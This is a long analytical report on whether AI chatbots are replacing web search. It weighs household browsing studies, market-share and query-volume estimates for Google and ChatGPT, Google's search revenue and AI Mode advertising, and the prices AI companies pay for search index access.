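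The two estimates also cover different kinds of users, so both can be true. The 39% fall is for people who had just begun using ChatGPT every week, while the estimate of no change is for people who used it without an account and gained one new feature. Only 3% of the households in these records (1,361 of 45,386) were regular users, meaning they used ChatGPT for three weeks running at some point in the ten months. If each of them cut their searches by 39%, and they had been searching about as much as everyone else, the panel's total would fall by only about 1.2%, which could easily go unnoticed in a search engine's total query count.

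There is less evidence about what people use chatbots for. Asking questions is the clearest case. People planning a trip may use both a chatbot and a search engine, and Shi and colleagues found no clear fall in clicks from search engines to social media.

Both studies support the conclusion that people who regularly use a chatbot eventually search less. The first estimated a 22% fall in searches and the latest a 39% fall, though neither estimate is precise. Better chatbots may be replacing more searches, but the margins of error overlap so much that the difference could be chance.

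### What the desktop records leave out

None of these estimates covers phones. Someone who stops using Google on their computer because they now ask ChatGPT on their phone is recorded as searching less, but not as a chatbot user. Someone who moves their Google searches to their phone is also recorded as searching less, even though they aren't. Much chatbot use evidently happens outside the panel. ChatGPT never reached more than about 8% of the active desktop households in a month, while Gholami and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly 40% of American adults had used generative AI by the end of 2024. Many more people will have ever used a chatbot than use one in a given month, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

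The search counts measure results pages loaded, so rephrased questions inflate them, as they do Google's own totals. The records don't include what people typed into ChatGPT, so researchers can see that a household used ChatGPT and searched less that month, but they can't match a question to the search it replaced.

The most recent data end in July 2025, before much of AI Mode's growth. According to UCLA Anderson Review, clickstream data from Datos show that Google queries of six to nine words have been growing fastest, which suggests that people now phrase searches as they would chatbot requests. By answering questions itself, Google may have won back some of those it lost in 2023. But assistants have also become far more capable, and people who have used one for two years may have dropped conventional search more completely than people who had used one for seven months.

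The magazine argues that the 2023 findings hold "even stronger three years later". But most of its evidence is about people clicking through to websites less, and clicks can fall sharply while people search as much as ever.

### Does chat work as well when it replaces search?

Browsing records show how many searches people gave up, but not whether they found what they wanted without them. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (Allu and Kagan, 2026) tested this in an experiment with 362 people from New York and New Jersey. Each participant chose the event they would most like to attend from about 4,000 real events on sale in New York City. Some used menus for the date and type of event and a box that matched exact words, much as on a ticket website. Others had only a chatbot that searched the same catalogue, and the rest had both.

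To measure how much people valued what they had chosen, the researchers asked them to pick between a ticket and various sums of cash, up to $50. One in 20 participants received what they had picked in one of these choices, selected at random, which gave participants a reason to answer honestly. The researchers had predicted that chat would beat the menus, because people can ask a chatbot for "something romantic for date night" and no menu has that option.

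| Average result | Menus | Chat only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of chosen event (dollars) | 27.93 | 24.97 | 30.44 |
| Time spent searching (minutes) | 2.75 | 3.57 | 2.91 |
| Satisfaction with chosen event (1 to 7) | 5.88 | 5.32 | 6.04 |

Chat alone did worst on every measure in the table. People who had only the chatbot took about 30% longer than people with menus and were less satisfied with both the event and the search. They also valued their event less than people who had both tools, although the difference in value between chat alone and menus alone could be chance. Adding a chatbot to the menus did not significantly change any measure. Chat did worse mainly among people who were browsing with nothing particular in mind. Those looking for a specific artist, venue or team did just as well with the chatbot.

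Allu and Kagan attribute the problem to how people use an empty text box. Without a menu of what was on offer, people asked for kinds of event that the catalogue didn't have, or made their requests too narrow. They also put their effort into writing requests, then tended to pick something near the top of the list instead of looking through it.

The results were the same with three OpenAI models, from the older GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5.4. However, the same software found the events in every case and the model only worded the reply, so a stronger model that ran its own searches, or asked people what sort of evening they wanted, might still have done better.

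The experiment supports Shah and Bender's argument, untested in their paper, that people often need to look around before they know what they want. It is weaker evidence that people need Google. The interface that beat the chatbot was a set of menus for a few thousand events, and nobody can build menus like that for the whole web. Google users, like chatbot users, start with an empty box and have to guess what might be out there.

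## Why do measures of market share and search volume disagree?

The household studies follow a few thousand people on desktop computers. Market-share figures and company totals cover far more people. These figures count different things, so most of them can be true at once even though they appear to conflict. StatCounter, a web-analytics firm, puts Google's share of search at about 90%, while *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite, puts it at 71%. OpenAI says ChatGPT runs a fifth as many searches as Google, while Google says its own queries are growing at their fastest pace in five years.

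| Claim | What it counts | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Google has about 90% of search (StatCounter) | Search engines only | All assistants |
| Google has 71% of search (Graphite) | Visits to search engines, plus search-like use of assistants | How many searches people make per visit |
| ChatGPT's searches equal a fifth of Google's (OpenAI) | Questions that send ChatGPT to the web | The source of the Google figure |
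| Google's fastest query growth in five years (Google) | All Google queries, including AI Mode | The growth rate and the total |

### From 90% to 71%

Google's share of the world's search market was about 90% before ChatGPT came out and about the same more than two years later, according to Marketplace (2025). This share compares Google only with other search engines, so it can't show a loss to chatbots. If Google and its rivals all lost half their searches to ChatGPT, Google would go from 90 out of 100 searches to 45 out of 50, which is still 90%.

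Graphite counted assistants as well as search engines. By its count, Google's worldwide share fell from 89% in 2023 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025, when ChatGPT had 20%. In the United States, Google had 75% and ChatGPT 12%.

Almost all of the gap between 90% and 71% comes from including assistants in the total. Among search engines alone, Graphite still puts Google's share at 90%. It estimates that there are 28 search-like visits to assistants for every 100 visits to search engines, which makes Google's share of the total $90/128$, or 70%. The remaining percentage point comes from Gemini, which Graphite counts as part of Google.

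The 28% figure is the uncertain one. Graphite started from an estimated 45 billion monthly sessions on five assistants, equal to 56% of search-engine visits, and counted roughly half of them as searches. It took that proportion from *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and academic economists that classified about a million messages from ordinary users. The study labelled 51.6% of messages as "asking", 34.6% as "doing" (such as drafting an email) and 13.8% as "expressing". Graphite calls the 28% an upper bound because "asking" includes not only questions like "Who was president after Lincoln?" but also requests for advice that few people would have typed into Google.

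The session counts come from Similarweb, a company that estimates web and app traffic. Graphite compared Similarweb's estimates for eight websites with the sites' own records and found a median correlation of 0.83 worldwide. The two series therefore rise and fall together, but estimates that were always double the true figure would correlate perfectly. Graphite could not check the app data, and apps account for 83% of assistant use. Graphite is also an agency that sells search and AI marketing services, and it acknowledges that it benefits if both search and AI look large and growing.

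### A session is not a search

A web visit ends after 30 minutes without activity, so ten Google searches in 15 minutes count as one visit. Graphite estimates that Google had 852 billion visits in 2024, and Google says it handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, which is about six searches per visit.

ChatGPT sessions are much shorter. Graphite's figures imply about 1.3 billion ChatGPT sessions a day in late 2025, when people were sending it about 2.5 billion prompts a day. That is just under two prompts per session, close to the 1.75 that Semrush found in American browsing data.

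The "asking" part of ChatGPT is about 29% the size of Google when measured in sessions, but about 9% when measured in questions. Counting sessions instead of questions therefore makes ChatGPT look about three times as big relative to Google.

Graphite's newer figures show how much these estimates can change. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives 76 billion sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, up 37% from a year earlier. This implies about 55 billion in September 2025, well above the 45 billion a month in the earlier study. The addition of DeepSeek may explain some of the difference, and revised estimates probably explain the rest. According to Southern (2026), in *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*, Graphite says in the update that it can no longer reliably compare the use of AI for search with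 search engines. The 71% figure is therefore a year old, and there is no newer one to replace it.

ChatGPT's share among assistants also depends on the measure. It had 81% of web and app sessions in September 2026, but about 53% of visits to AI websites according to Similarweb's *Is AI Replacing Search?*. Fortune (2026), citing the data firm Apptopia, reports an app share of 45.3%. Counting sessions favours whichever app people open most often. Similarweb and Apptopia agree that ChatGPT has been losing share quickly. On Apptopia's figures, one of the main gainers is Google's Gemini, which rose from 14.7% to 25.2% in a year.

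### What a fifth of Google means

OpenAI's claim is a ratio, and people easily mistake it for a market share. If ChatGPT runs $r$ searches for each one on Google, its share of the two combined is

$$\frac{r}{1+r}$$

With $r = 1/5$, this share is one sixth, or 16.7%, which leaves Google with 83.3%. The ratio and the share are easy to mix up. In 2025, Gizmodo wrote that ChatGPT's volume was equal to a sixth of Google's, which made ChatGPT's share of the combined total a seventh. Gizmodo counted every prompt, including requests to write code or polish a letter.

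The result depends heavily on what counts as a search. Ahrefs' *ChatGPT Has 12% of Google's Search Volume* (2026) starts from 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day in July 2025 and 13.7 billion Google searches. The table applies several definitions of a search to those two numbers and adds OpenAI's later claim.

| What counts as a ChatGPT search | Per day (billions) | Ratio to Google (%) | Share of combined total (%) |
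|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt | 2.50 | 18.2 | 15.4 |
| Tasks people used to do on Google (65%) | 1.63 | 11.9 | 10.6 |
| "Asking" (51.6%) | 1.29 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| "Seeking information" (24%) | 0.60 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| OpenAI's count, November 2026 | Not stated | 20 | 16.7 |

The 65% comes from Patrick Stox of Ahrefs, who judged which of the study's example prompts people would once have taken to Google, according to PPC Land. The 24% is the usage study's own category for information-seeking. It is probably too narrow, because the study counts practical guidance separately, and people have always used search to find out how to do things. The choice of percentage also affects whether ChatGPT ranks above Bing. PPC Land puts Bing at about 1.2 billion searches a day, which is twice ChatGPT's total using the 24% share and a quarter below it using the 65% share.

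Information-seeking rose from 14% of ChatGPT use to 24% in the year to July 2025. At 14%, the same 2.5 billion prompts would have made ChatGPT only 2.6% the size of Google. That 24% may well have risen since, so the 4.4% in the table is probably too low now.

Clicks provide a rough check on the 2025 figures. Peec AI, which sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers, starts from an estimate that ChatGPT sends websites 0.6% as many clicks as Google does. About 40% of Google searches lead to a click on another site, compared with about 5% of AI answers, so a click from ChatGPT represents about eight times as many questions as a click from Google. Multiplying 0.6% by eight puts ChatGPT's question volume at 4.8% of Google's, close to the information-seeking row. The 5% is uncertain because some of the evidence for it comes from Google's AI Mode. If the true rate for ChatGPT were 3%, the result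 would be 8%.

### Can OpenAI's figure be right?

OpenAI's figure of 20% is higher than every 2025 figure in the table, including the one that counts all prompts. ChatGPT has grown since then. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Adam Fry said it had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 1 billion two months earlier.

That growth isn't enough by itself to bring ChatGPT's searches to a fifth of Google's. In October 2025, ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users and 2.5 billion prompts a day, or 3.1 prompts a day for each weekly user. At the same rate, 1.2 billion users would send 3.75 billion prompts a day. A fifth of Google's 13.7 billion daily searches is 2.7 billion, so ChatGPT would have to search the web for 73% of all prompts. In Semrush's highest reading, 66.3% of sessions had search enabled, according to MediaPost. At the 34.5% that Semrush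 found in February 2026, ChatGPT's searches would be only about 9% of Google's.

The gap could exist because people now ask twice as many questions each, because ChatGPT searches far more often than it did in February, or because OpenAI used a lower figure for Google. Fry said that people had moved into topics that need current information, such as places, finance and health, which would make ChatGPT search more often. OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two volumes, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

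Even an accurate count of ChatGPT searches would be a better guide to demand for a search index than to how many questions Google has lost. The count leaves out requests to explain a term, for example, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI заявила про стрімке зростання пошуку через ChatGPT* (2026). People used to type many of those questions into Google. The count also rises whenever OpenAI makes ChatGPT search more often, even if nobody asks anything new.

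### Google's fastest growth in five years

Google publishes even less. When Pichai made the claim about query growth in October 2026, he gave no growth rate and no total, and Abu-Fadel notes that Alphabet didn't say how much of the growth came from any particular search product. The claim is compatible with rapid growth, but also with growth of 3% after several years at 2%. Google has made similar claims since at least August 2025, when it said that people were "searching more than ever", which would be true in most years for any growing service.

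The football World Cup may have helped third-quarter growth. Its last rounds were in July, and there had been no World Cup the summer before. Pichai said in July that Search usage hit an all-time high during the tournament.

It also isn't clear what Google counts as a query. Search Console, Google's reporting tool for site owners, records each follow-up question in AI Mode as a new query. If someone used to search once and open three pages, and now asks one question and three follow-ups, Search Console counts four queries instead of one. GSC Wizard's *AI Mode Queries in Search Console* examined 155 websites over 16 months and found queries such as "yes please", which make sense only as replies to a chatbot. These replies grew 21-fold. Google has not publicly defined an AI Mode query, and it may use a different rule for the totals it describes to investors.

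### Is an AI Mode question a search?

In October 2026, AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of the searches in Similarweb's data (Goodwin, 2026, *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*). The average number of prompts per AI Mode session had more than doubled since January.

These two figures suggest how much Google's total could rise because of longer conversations. If Similarweb counts each prompt as a search, AI Mode would have produced less than half as many searches at January's session length, a difference of more than 3% of all searches. That is more than the 1.5 to 2% rise in American queries that Mehta found after Google introduced AI Overviews. Some of the extra prompts will have replaced ordinary searches, so the net effect is smaller, but a few per cent could easily be the difference between an ordinary year and the best in five.

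Both the 6.8% and Google's announcement that AI Mode has more than a billion monthly users can be right, even though the 6.8% looks small in comparison. Someone who tries AI Mode once in a month and makes a hundred ordinary searches counts as a monthly user, but only about 1% of their searches go through AI Mode.

Whether a question typed into Google's AI Mode counts as a search or an assistant question depends on which part of the search engine is being measured. It counts as a search when measuring how well Google keeps its users or how much its index is used. But it takes as much use away from the results page as a question typed into ChatGPT does.

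Grouping queries by company gives different totals from grouping them by the kind of page people see. For every 100 Google queries, 6.8 are in AI Mode, and OpenAI claims 20 for ChatGPT. By company, Google has $100/120$, or 83%. By kind of page, assistants have $26.8/120$, or 22%, compared with 16.7% for ChatGPT alone. The remaining 93.2 Google queries are not all conventional either, since Similarweb finds AI Overviews on more than 40% of American searches. AI Mode's share of Google's queries is far below the nearly one-third needed for Gartner's forecast to hold.

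### Why 95% overlap says little

Similarweb found that 95% of ChatGPT users also used Google in September 2025. In May 2026 the figure was still 95%, although visits to AI platforms had grown 70% in a year. Similarweb argues that the overlap would be falling if people were replacing search with AI, and concludes that they are using AI in addition to search.

The overlap is high mainly because Google's audience is so big. In one such estimate, reported by The Decoder, 3.2 billion people used Google, 462 million visited ChatGPT, and 441 million did both. Most large groups of internet users would overlap heavily with an audience the size of Google's. As a share of Google's users, the overlap with ChatGPT is only 14%.

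The bigger problem is that a single visit counts someone as a Google user. A person who cuts back from 100 searches a month to one stays in the 95%. If all 441 million did that, the overlap wouldn't change, but Google would lose nearly 14% of its searches, assuming they had searched as much as everyone else.

The desktop records that Shi and colleagues used show a similar pattern. According to Search Engine Journal's *People Aren’t Leaving Google For AI. They’re Using Both*, Google consistently reached about 49% of the households in that panel, even though those that started using ChatGPT eventually made far fewer searches.

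Similarweb concedes that its figure doesn't measure how many questions people have moved from search engines to language models. The figure also leaves out desktop apps and software that calls a model directly, where Similarweb thinks replacement is most likely. The steady 95% is still good evidence against the claim that large numbers of people have given up Google entirely.

Surveys have the same limitation. The Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 49% had ever used a chatbot and 42% used one to find information. The 42% is compatible with the estimate that ChatGPT's information-seeking was only 4.4% of Google's volume, because it includes people who ask a chatbot one factual question a month. Pew also found that 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so more American adults have read a model's answer on a search page than have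 ever used a chatbot. This makes it even harder to separate people who search from people who use AI.

### What the totals can settle

Google's search volume has not collapsed. Google's own statements are weak evidence for this, but Graphite reaches the same conclusion from Similarweb's data, in which worldwide visits to search engines have been roughly flat for six years. Search volume may have declined modestly in some places. In the same data, American visits to Google fell about 6%, from 15.3 billion in January 2021 to 14.4 billion in January 2024, although January 2021 was during the pandemic, when people were stuck at home. Search revenue, which Alphabet has to report, has also kept growing.

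The total number of searches and assistant questions has almost certainly grown. If search engine use has held steady, any use of assistants for the same purpose adds to the total. The size of the increase is much less certain. Graphite puts it at 26% worldwide, counted in sessions. It gives the period as 2024 to 2025 in one place and early 2023 to late 2025 in another, and only the longer period fits its other numbers. In July 2025, information-seeking prompts to ChatGPT added about 4% to Google's volume. Some of the increase is also double counting, because people often use both tools for the same task.

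The total can grow even while chatbots take searches away from Google, so its growth doesn't support Graphite's further claim that AI use is "incremental to search". Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google handled 100 searches before chatbots existed and would be handling 112 today without them. Instead it handles 106, and people ask assistants another 20 questions. Google has grown by 6% and the total by 26%, but Google has still lost six searches to chatbots. No market-share report or earnings call can provide the 112, the number of searches Google would have handled without chatbots. The household studies use comparison groups to estimate it.

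Google CEO Sundar Pichai told developers in May 2026, "When people use our AI-powered features in Search, they use Search more." Usage records alone can't establish that the features cause the increase, for the same reason that simple comparisons of chatbot users mislead. Stephanie Wang and four colleagues tested part of this claim in an experiment described by Search Engine Journal. They recruited 1,100 American Chrome users and randomly chose some to have their Google searches sent to AI Mode for a week. Those people had 0.92 fewer search sessions a day, from an average of 4.0, and the share who tried Bing, DuckDuckGo or Yahoo rose by 11 percentage points.

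This is the opposite of what Pichai described, but the participants had AI Mode forced on them, and people who choose it may behave differently. The result is also measured in sessions, and people who stay in a conversation to ask follow-up questions could have fewer sessions and still send Google more queries.

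## Does a search company earn more or less when a model writes the answer?

Google can handle more queries than ever and still earn less, because it earns money from a search only when someone clicks an advertisement, and most results pages don't have any. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), the JP Morgan analyst Douglas Anmuth said that advertisements had historically appeared on about 20% of queries. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, didn't dispute the figure and saw "upside" in it.

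A search company's profit from its results pages is roughly

$$Q\,(A\,C\,P - S)$$

where $Q$ is the number of queries, $A$ is the share that show advertisements, $C$ is the average number of paid clicks on each query that shows them, $P$ is the average price per click, and $S$ is the average cost of answering a query. The payments Google makes to Apple and others for sending it searches would come off this total. For a sense of scale, nearly $200 billion from about 5 trillion searches a year is 4 cents a search, or 20 cents for each search with advertisements.

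### How a model could change each term

The number of queries could rise if people find they can ask harder questions, or fall if one good answer replaces several searches.

A language model could raise the share of queries with advertisements because it can work out what someone wants from a long, rambling question. According to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), Gemini has helped Google show advertisements on longer, more complex searches that were previously hard to earn money from. Google also sells AI Max, which matches advertisers to queries they weren't reaching before. But conversations also produce queries that advertisers don't want to buy, such as "yes please".

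Paid clicks could fall if the answer satisfies the reader or pushes the advertisements out of sight, but clicks on sponsored results held steady under AI Overviews, as a later section explains. The price of a click could rise if the person has already compared five mattresses with the model's help and is ready to buy. On the April call, the analyst Mark Shmulik asked whether AI tools were shortening the route to a purchase in this way. Schindler replied by talking about the growth in queries.

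The cost of answering, $S$, is the easiest term to predict. It rises when a model writes the answer, because that takes computing power on top of the search itself, but the increase shrinks as models become cheaper to run.

### Five quarters of revenue

The table shows revenue from what Alphabet calls "Google Search & other". The figures for the third quarter of 2025 come from Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), and those for the next two quarters come from the calls already mentioned. For the second quarter of 2026, Pichai gave the growth rate, and *Google Search Revenue Growth Eases After A Year Of Acceleration* (Southern, 2026) reported the dollar amount. The latest figures come from Alphabet's earnings report, as cited in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

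| Quarter | Search revenue ($ billion) | Growth on a year earlier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 56.6 | 15 |
| Q4 2025 | 63.1 | 17 |
| Q1 2026 | 60.4 | 19 |
| Q2 2026 | 63.3 | 17 |
| Q3 2026 | 63.4 | 12 |

Growth had been 10% in the first quarter of 2025 and 12% in the second, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Hits $63B, Details AI Mode Ad Tests*, so it sped up for four quarters in a row while Google was expanding AI Overviews and AI Mode. In February 2026, an analyst asked Pichai whether the new features were taking revenue from the old business, and he said Google had seen no evidence of it.

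In the third quarter of 2026, Google reported its fastest query growth in five years, but its search revenue barely changed from the second quarter. Between the same two quarters a year earlier, search revenue had risen by more than 4%.

### Why growth slowed

Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit a Five-Year High, and Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, goes through the reasons Alphabet gave. Schindler listed four:

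- Currency movements, which he called the largest single cause.
- Some retailers in the Asia-Pacific region cut their advertising after the EU ended a customs exemption for cheap imports.
- Media and entertainment companies went back to normal spending after the football World Cup had lifted the second quarter.
- AI Mode queries grew quickly, and this "had an impact because of the lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode."

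Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, added that growth had begun speeding up in the third quarter of 2025, which made the comparison harder.

Forrester argues that AI Mode is the only one of these causes that will grow, because Google is promoting it. He estimates that currency explains one or two points of the five-point fall in growth. He runs a company that measures how visible brands are in AI answers, so he benefits if people believe that money is moving into them.

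Ashkenazi's point deserves more weight than Forrester gives it. Search revenue in the second quarter was 31% higher than two years earlier ($1.12 \times 1.17 = 1.31$), and in the third quarter it was 29% higher ($1.15 \times 1.12 = 1.29$). If two-year growth had stayed at 31%, annual growth would still have dropped from 17% to about 14% in the third quarter. The harder comparison therefore accounts for about three of the five points, which leaves about two for Schindler's four causes together. If currency really was the largest of those, AI Mode reduced Google's growth by less than one point. The reduction could be larger if something else, such as the extra queries, offset part of it.

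Alphabet's quarterly filing, as summarised by Rijo, casts doubt on the currency explanation. Paid clicks grew by 11% over the first nine months of 2026 but by only 8% in the third quarter, so growth in the first half must have been about 12 or 13%. The price per click rose by 4% over both the nine months and the third quarter. A stronger dollar reduces the dollar value of a foreign click but doesn't reduce the number of clicks. If currency had been the main problem, growth in the price per click should have slowed instead. Currency could still have mattered if advertisers abroad started paying more just as the dollar strengthened. But a slowdown in clicks is what one would expect if more queries were going to a page with few advertisements, or if some retailers had stopped advertising.

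Alphabet's main class of shares fell 12.6% the day after the results, the worst fall since the company went public in 2004, according to *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026). The fall doesn't clearly show what investors thought of AI Mode, because Alphabet had also spent $9 billion more cash than it brought in that quarter.

### Revenue per query

If revenue grows at a rate $r$ and queries at a rate $g$, revenue per query changes by

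$$\frac{1+r}{1+g} - 1$$

In the third quarter of 2026, revenue growth $r$ was 12%. If queries grew by 5%, revenue per query rose by 6.7%. If queries grew by 12%, revenue per query didn't change, and if they grew by 20%, it fell by 6.7%.

Outsiders can't finish the calculation because Google hasn't published $g$ or said how it counts follow-up questions in AI Mode. The "Search & other" revenue figure also includes advertisements in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play, so it doesn't match the queries exactly.

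Even without the exact query growth rates, we can tell that revenue per query did worse in the third quarter than in the second, because revenue growth fell from 17% to 12% while query growth was at least as high as before. Since $1.12/1.17$ is 0.957, the ratio of revenue per query to its level a year earlier must have fallen by at least 4% between the two quarters.

A search company can earn less per query and still earn more in total. Suppose Google earns 4 cents from an ordinary search and 2 cents from an AI Mode question, so 100 AI Mode questions earn $2.00. If 40 of them replaced ordinary Google searches, which would have earned $1.60, Google gains 40 cents. If 70 did, Google loses 80 cents, because those searches would have earned $2.80. The other questions might have gone to ChatGPT or not been asked at all. AI Mode therefore adds to revenue if the share of its questions that replace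 ordinary searches is smaller than its revenue per question divided by the revenue from an ordinary search. Google hasn't published that share or that ratio.

### Is the gap temporary?

AI Mode may earn less only because Google has hardly begun selling ads in it. In February 2026, Schindler told investors that Google was in "the early stages of experimenting" and was testing ads below the answer. Google was also piloting Direct Offers, which show a retailer's special offer to someone who seems ready to buy. By April, Gap, L'Oréal and Chewy had signed up to test Direct Offers, and Google was trying a format that lists shops selling the products an answer recommends.

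All this was in the United States. Google first expanded the advertisements to other countries in late October 2026, after the third quarter had ended (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Google takes AI Mode ads global as Search growth slows*). AI Mode had by then been available around the world for about a year and had more than a billion monthly users, but those outside the United States had apparently seen no advertisements in it. It had therefore probably earned less per query than ordinary search.

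Google has closed a similar gap before. Alphabet says YouTube Shorts, its feed of very short videos, now earns more per hour watched in the United States than ordinary YouTube videos. But a written answer lacks the natural place for an advertisement that a feed has after every video.

The case for a lasting loss starts from that lack of space. A results page can show several advertisements in a list that people are already scanning, but someone who has read a satisfactory answer has little reason to look below it. Google sells its advertising space by auction, so having fewer spaces also affects the price. In a simplified auction, suppose five advertisers are willing to pay $5, $4, $3, $2 and $1 for a click, and each winner pays the next bid down. With four spaces that get one click each, Google earns $4 + $3 + $2 + $1, or $10, at an average of $2.50 a click. With one space and one click,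 it earns $4, so its income falls by 60% even though the price per click rises by 60%. To make up the difference, the single advertisement would need 2.5 clicks for every one it got before.

That might be possible if the model matches the advertisement to the person much better. A conversation also has several answers, each with room for an advertisement, and AI Mode sessions have been getting longer. But the extra room is valuable only if the follow-up questions are about things people buy.

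ChatGPT, where OpenAI already sells advertising, should eventually provide a good test because it has no conventional results page. Battelle (2026), in *Google Has Lapped ChatGPT. Now What?*, thought the business was off to a "decent start" but doubted that it could overtake Google's. He doesn't say how much a ChatGPT question earns, so his judgement does little to show whether answers can carry as much advertising as lists of results. Google had not put advertisements in its Gemini app by April 2026. Schindler said then that formats that worked in AI Mode should work in the app too, but that Google wasn't rushing.

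The third-quarter results therefore fit both explanations. At least part of the gap is likely to close, because advertisements have yet to appear abroad. Revenue per AI Mode query in the United States would be better evidence about the rest, since advertisers there have had longer to get used to the new formats. If it stayed well below revenue per similar ordinary search for another year or two, a lasting loss would be the better explanation.

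### What an answer costs

Battelle once thought that Google could never afford to put a chatbot in its search engine. He changed his mind because AI Mode runs on Google's Flash models, which he says cost "orders of magnitude less" to run than the most capable models.

Google's own cost figures are all relative. Alphabet says Google cut the cost of serving a unit of Gemini's output by 78% during 2025. By April 2026, the cost of "core AI responses" in Search had fallen by more than 30% since Google moved AI Overviews and AI Mode to Gemini 3. In July, Pichai said an AI Mode response cost less than at any time since the product's launch.

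These percentages can't show whether the answers are profitable unless we know the starting cost. A fall of 78% could take the cost of an answer from 1 cent to 0.22 cents, or from 10 cents to 2.2. If an average search earns 4 cents, a cost of 0.22 cents would hardly matter, but 2.2 cents would take more than half the income. Longer answers, or more work by the model before it replies, can also cancel the savings. An answer that used about four and a half times as many units at the new price would cost as much as the old one.

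Operating profit at Google Services, the division that contains Search, YouTube and subscriptions, grew 24% in the first quarter of 2026, while its revenue grew 16%. Its profit margin rose from about 42% to 45.3%. AI answers were clearly not ruining Google's business at that point, although rising YouTube subscriptions could have hidden some of the cost of those answers.

Alphabet's operating profit rose by 30% in the third quarter, but much of the increase came from Google Cloud, which rents computing power to other companies. Without Cloud's profit and the charges for European fines in both years, operating profit fell to about $30.5 billion, from $31.1 billion a year earlier, while revenue from Google Services grew by 11%. Costs outside Cloud therefore rose faster than revenue, but they include research on new models and the self-driving car company Waymo, so it isn't clear how much AI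 answers contributed. The pressure on profit will probably continue. In April, Ashkenazi told investors to expect higher depreciation and energy bills from the data centres Alphabet is building.

### Why rising revenue isn't enough

Google's search revenue came to about $250 billion over the four quarters to September 2026. This suggests that language models and search engines are not simple substitutes, though revenue can also rise for reasons unrelated to whether the two are complements.

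Companies may just have been spending more on advertising. In the third quarter of 2025, YouTube's advertising revenue grew by 15%, as fast as search revenue, even though people don't use YouTube for AI Overviews. Search then grew 8 percentage points faster than YouTube in each of the next two quarters and 4 points faster in the second quarter of 2026, so some of the growth seems specific to search. However, the comparison overstates search's lead in late 2025, because YouTube's revenue a year earlier had included heavy spending on the American elections. Currency movements also added three points to Alphabet's total growth in the first quarter of 2026. Without them, search's 19% growth might have been closer to 16%.

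Higher prices also raise revenue, and they accounted for about a third of the growth in search revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Advertisers may be paying more because the clicks are better, but Google also has about 90% of the search-engine market, and advertisers who want to reach people as they search have few alternatives. Such a company can raise its prices even if its product hasn't improved. The auction example shows another way that the price of a click can rise while the business gets worse.

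Language models may also be increasing revenue without writing any answers. According to Alphabet, more than 30% of what Google's customers spend on search advertising now goes through AI Max or Performance Max, Google's automated campaign tools. If these tools match advertisements to queries better, models are making Google's advertising business more valuable. They would do so even on a page of links, so any revenue they add isn't evidence that AI answers increase revenue.

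Google could find out by turning AI Mode off for a random sample of users and comparing what it earns from them with what it earns from everyone else. On 30 October 2026, two days after the results, one user reported that the AI Mode button had vanished from a Chrome session, and some news sites treated this as a test. Rijo notes that Search Engine Roundtable, which publicised the report, couldn't reproduce it and that Google hadn't commented. Google also introduced AI Mode advertisements in 10 more countries that week, which suggests it wasn't about to abandon the product.

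## What do AI companies pay for access to a search index, and can they build their own?

An AI company without a search index can rent one, copy another company's results or build its own. The prices these companies pay and the legal risks they take are evidence of how much an index is worth to them, but prices also depend on what alternatives the buyer has.

Suppose a lookup in the best index adds 5 cents to the value of an assistant's answer. A lookup in a rival index adds 4.5 cents and costs 0.5 cents, which leaves the assistant's maker 4 cents better off. The maker will therefore pay no more than 1 cent for the best index. If the rival closes, it will pay up to 5 cents, even though the best index is no better than before. In general, the most it will pay is

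$$p_{\max} = v_{\text{best}} - (v_{\text{rival}} - p_{\text{rival}})$$

where $v$ is what a lookup adds to the answer and $p$ is what it costs. A high price can mean that an index is very useful, or just that nobody else sells a good one.

### What a thousand searches cost

Google and Microsoft charge software developers extra for grounding, which lets a model search the web before it answers. Google charged $35 per 1,000 searches when it introduced the service in late 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google adds search to Gemini API with premium pricing*. By August 2026, it charged $14. Microsoft's price for Bing results used with a language model started at $28 in 2024, according to its *Pricing for Bing Search APIs, with your LLM*. Microsoft charged $35 for a replacement service in 2025, and its *Grounding with Bing* lists a price of $14 in June 2026.

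Most of the smaller sellers charge less, but Kagi charges more. Brave, which makes a web browser and runs its own search engine, charges $5, according to its *Getting started*. The prices in the table for Linkup, Exa and Tavily come from *Cheapest web search API* (2026), on the comparison site Syftly, and those for Kagi come from *Brave Search API vs Kagi Search API Pricing (2026)*, on another comparison site, CostBench.

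| Service | Earlier price per 1,000 ($) | Price in 2026 ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Google grounding | 35 (late 2024) | 14 |
| Bing results for language models | 28 (2024), 35 (2025) | 14 |
| Brave | 3 or 5 (October 2025) | 5 |
| Linkup | | 5 |
| Exa | | 7 |
| Tavily | | 8 |
| Kagi | | 15 to 25 |

Google lowered its rate for search but also changed what it counts. For its older models, it charged $35 per 1,000 prompts, however many searches each prompt led to. For Gemini 3 and later models, it charges $14 per 1,000 search queries. The new rate is cheaper only if a prompt leads to fewer than 2.5 queries on average. Gemini sends about three for each question it looks up, so 1,000 of these questions now cost about $42, or about 20% more than before.

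The free allowance has shrunk too. According to *Grounding free quota*, a post on Google's developer forum, the old $35 rate applied only after 1,500 free queries a day. Google now gives developers 5,000 a month. A developer who grounded 1,500 prompts a day used to pay nothing. If each prompt uses three queries, that developer now pays $1,820 a month, because 130,000 of the 135,000 monthly queries exceed the allowance.

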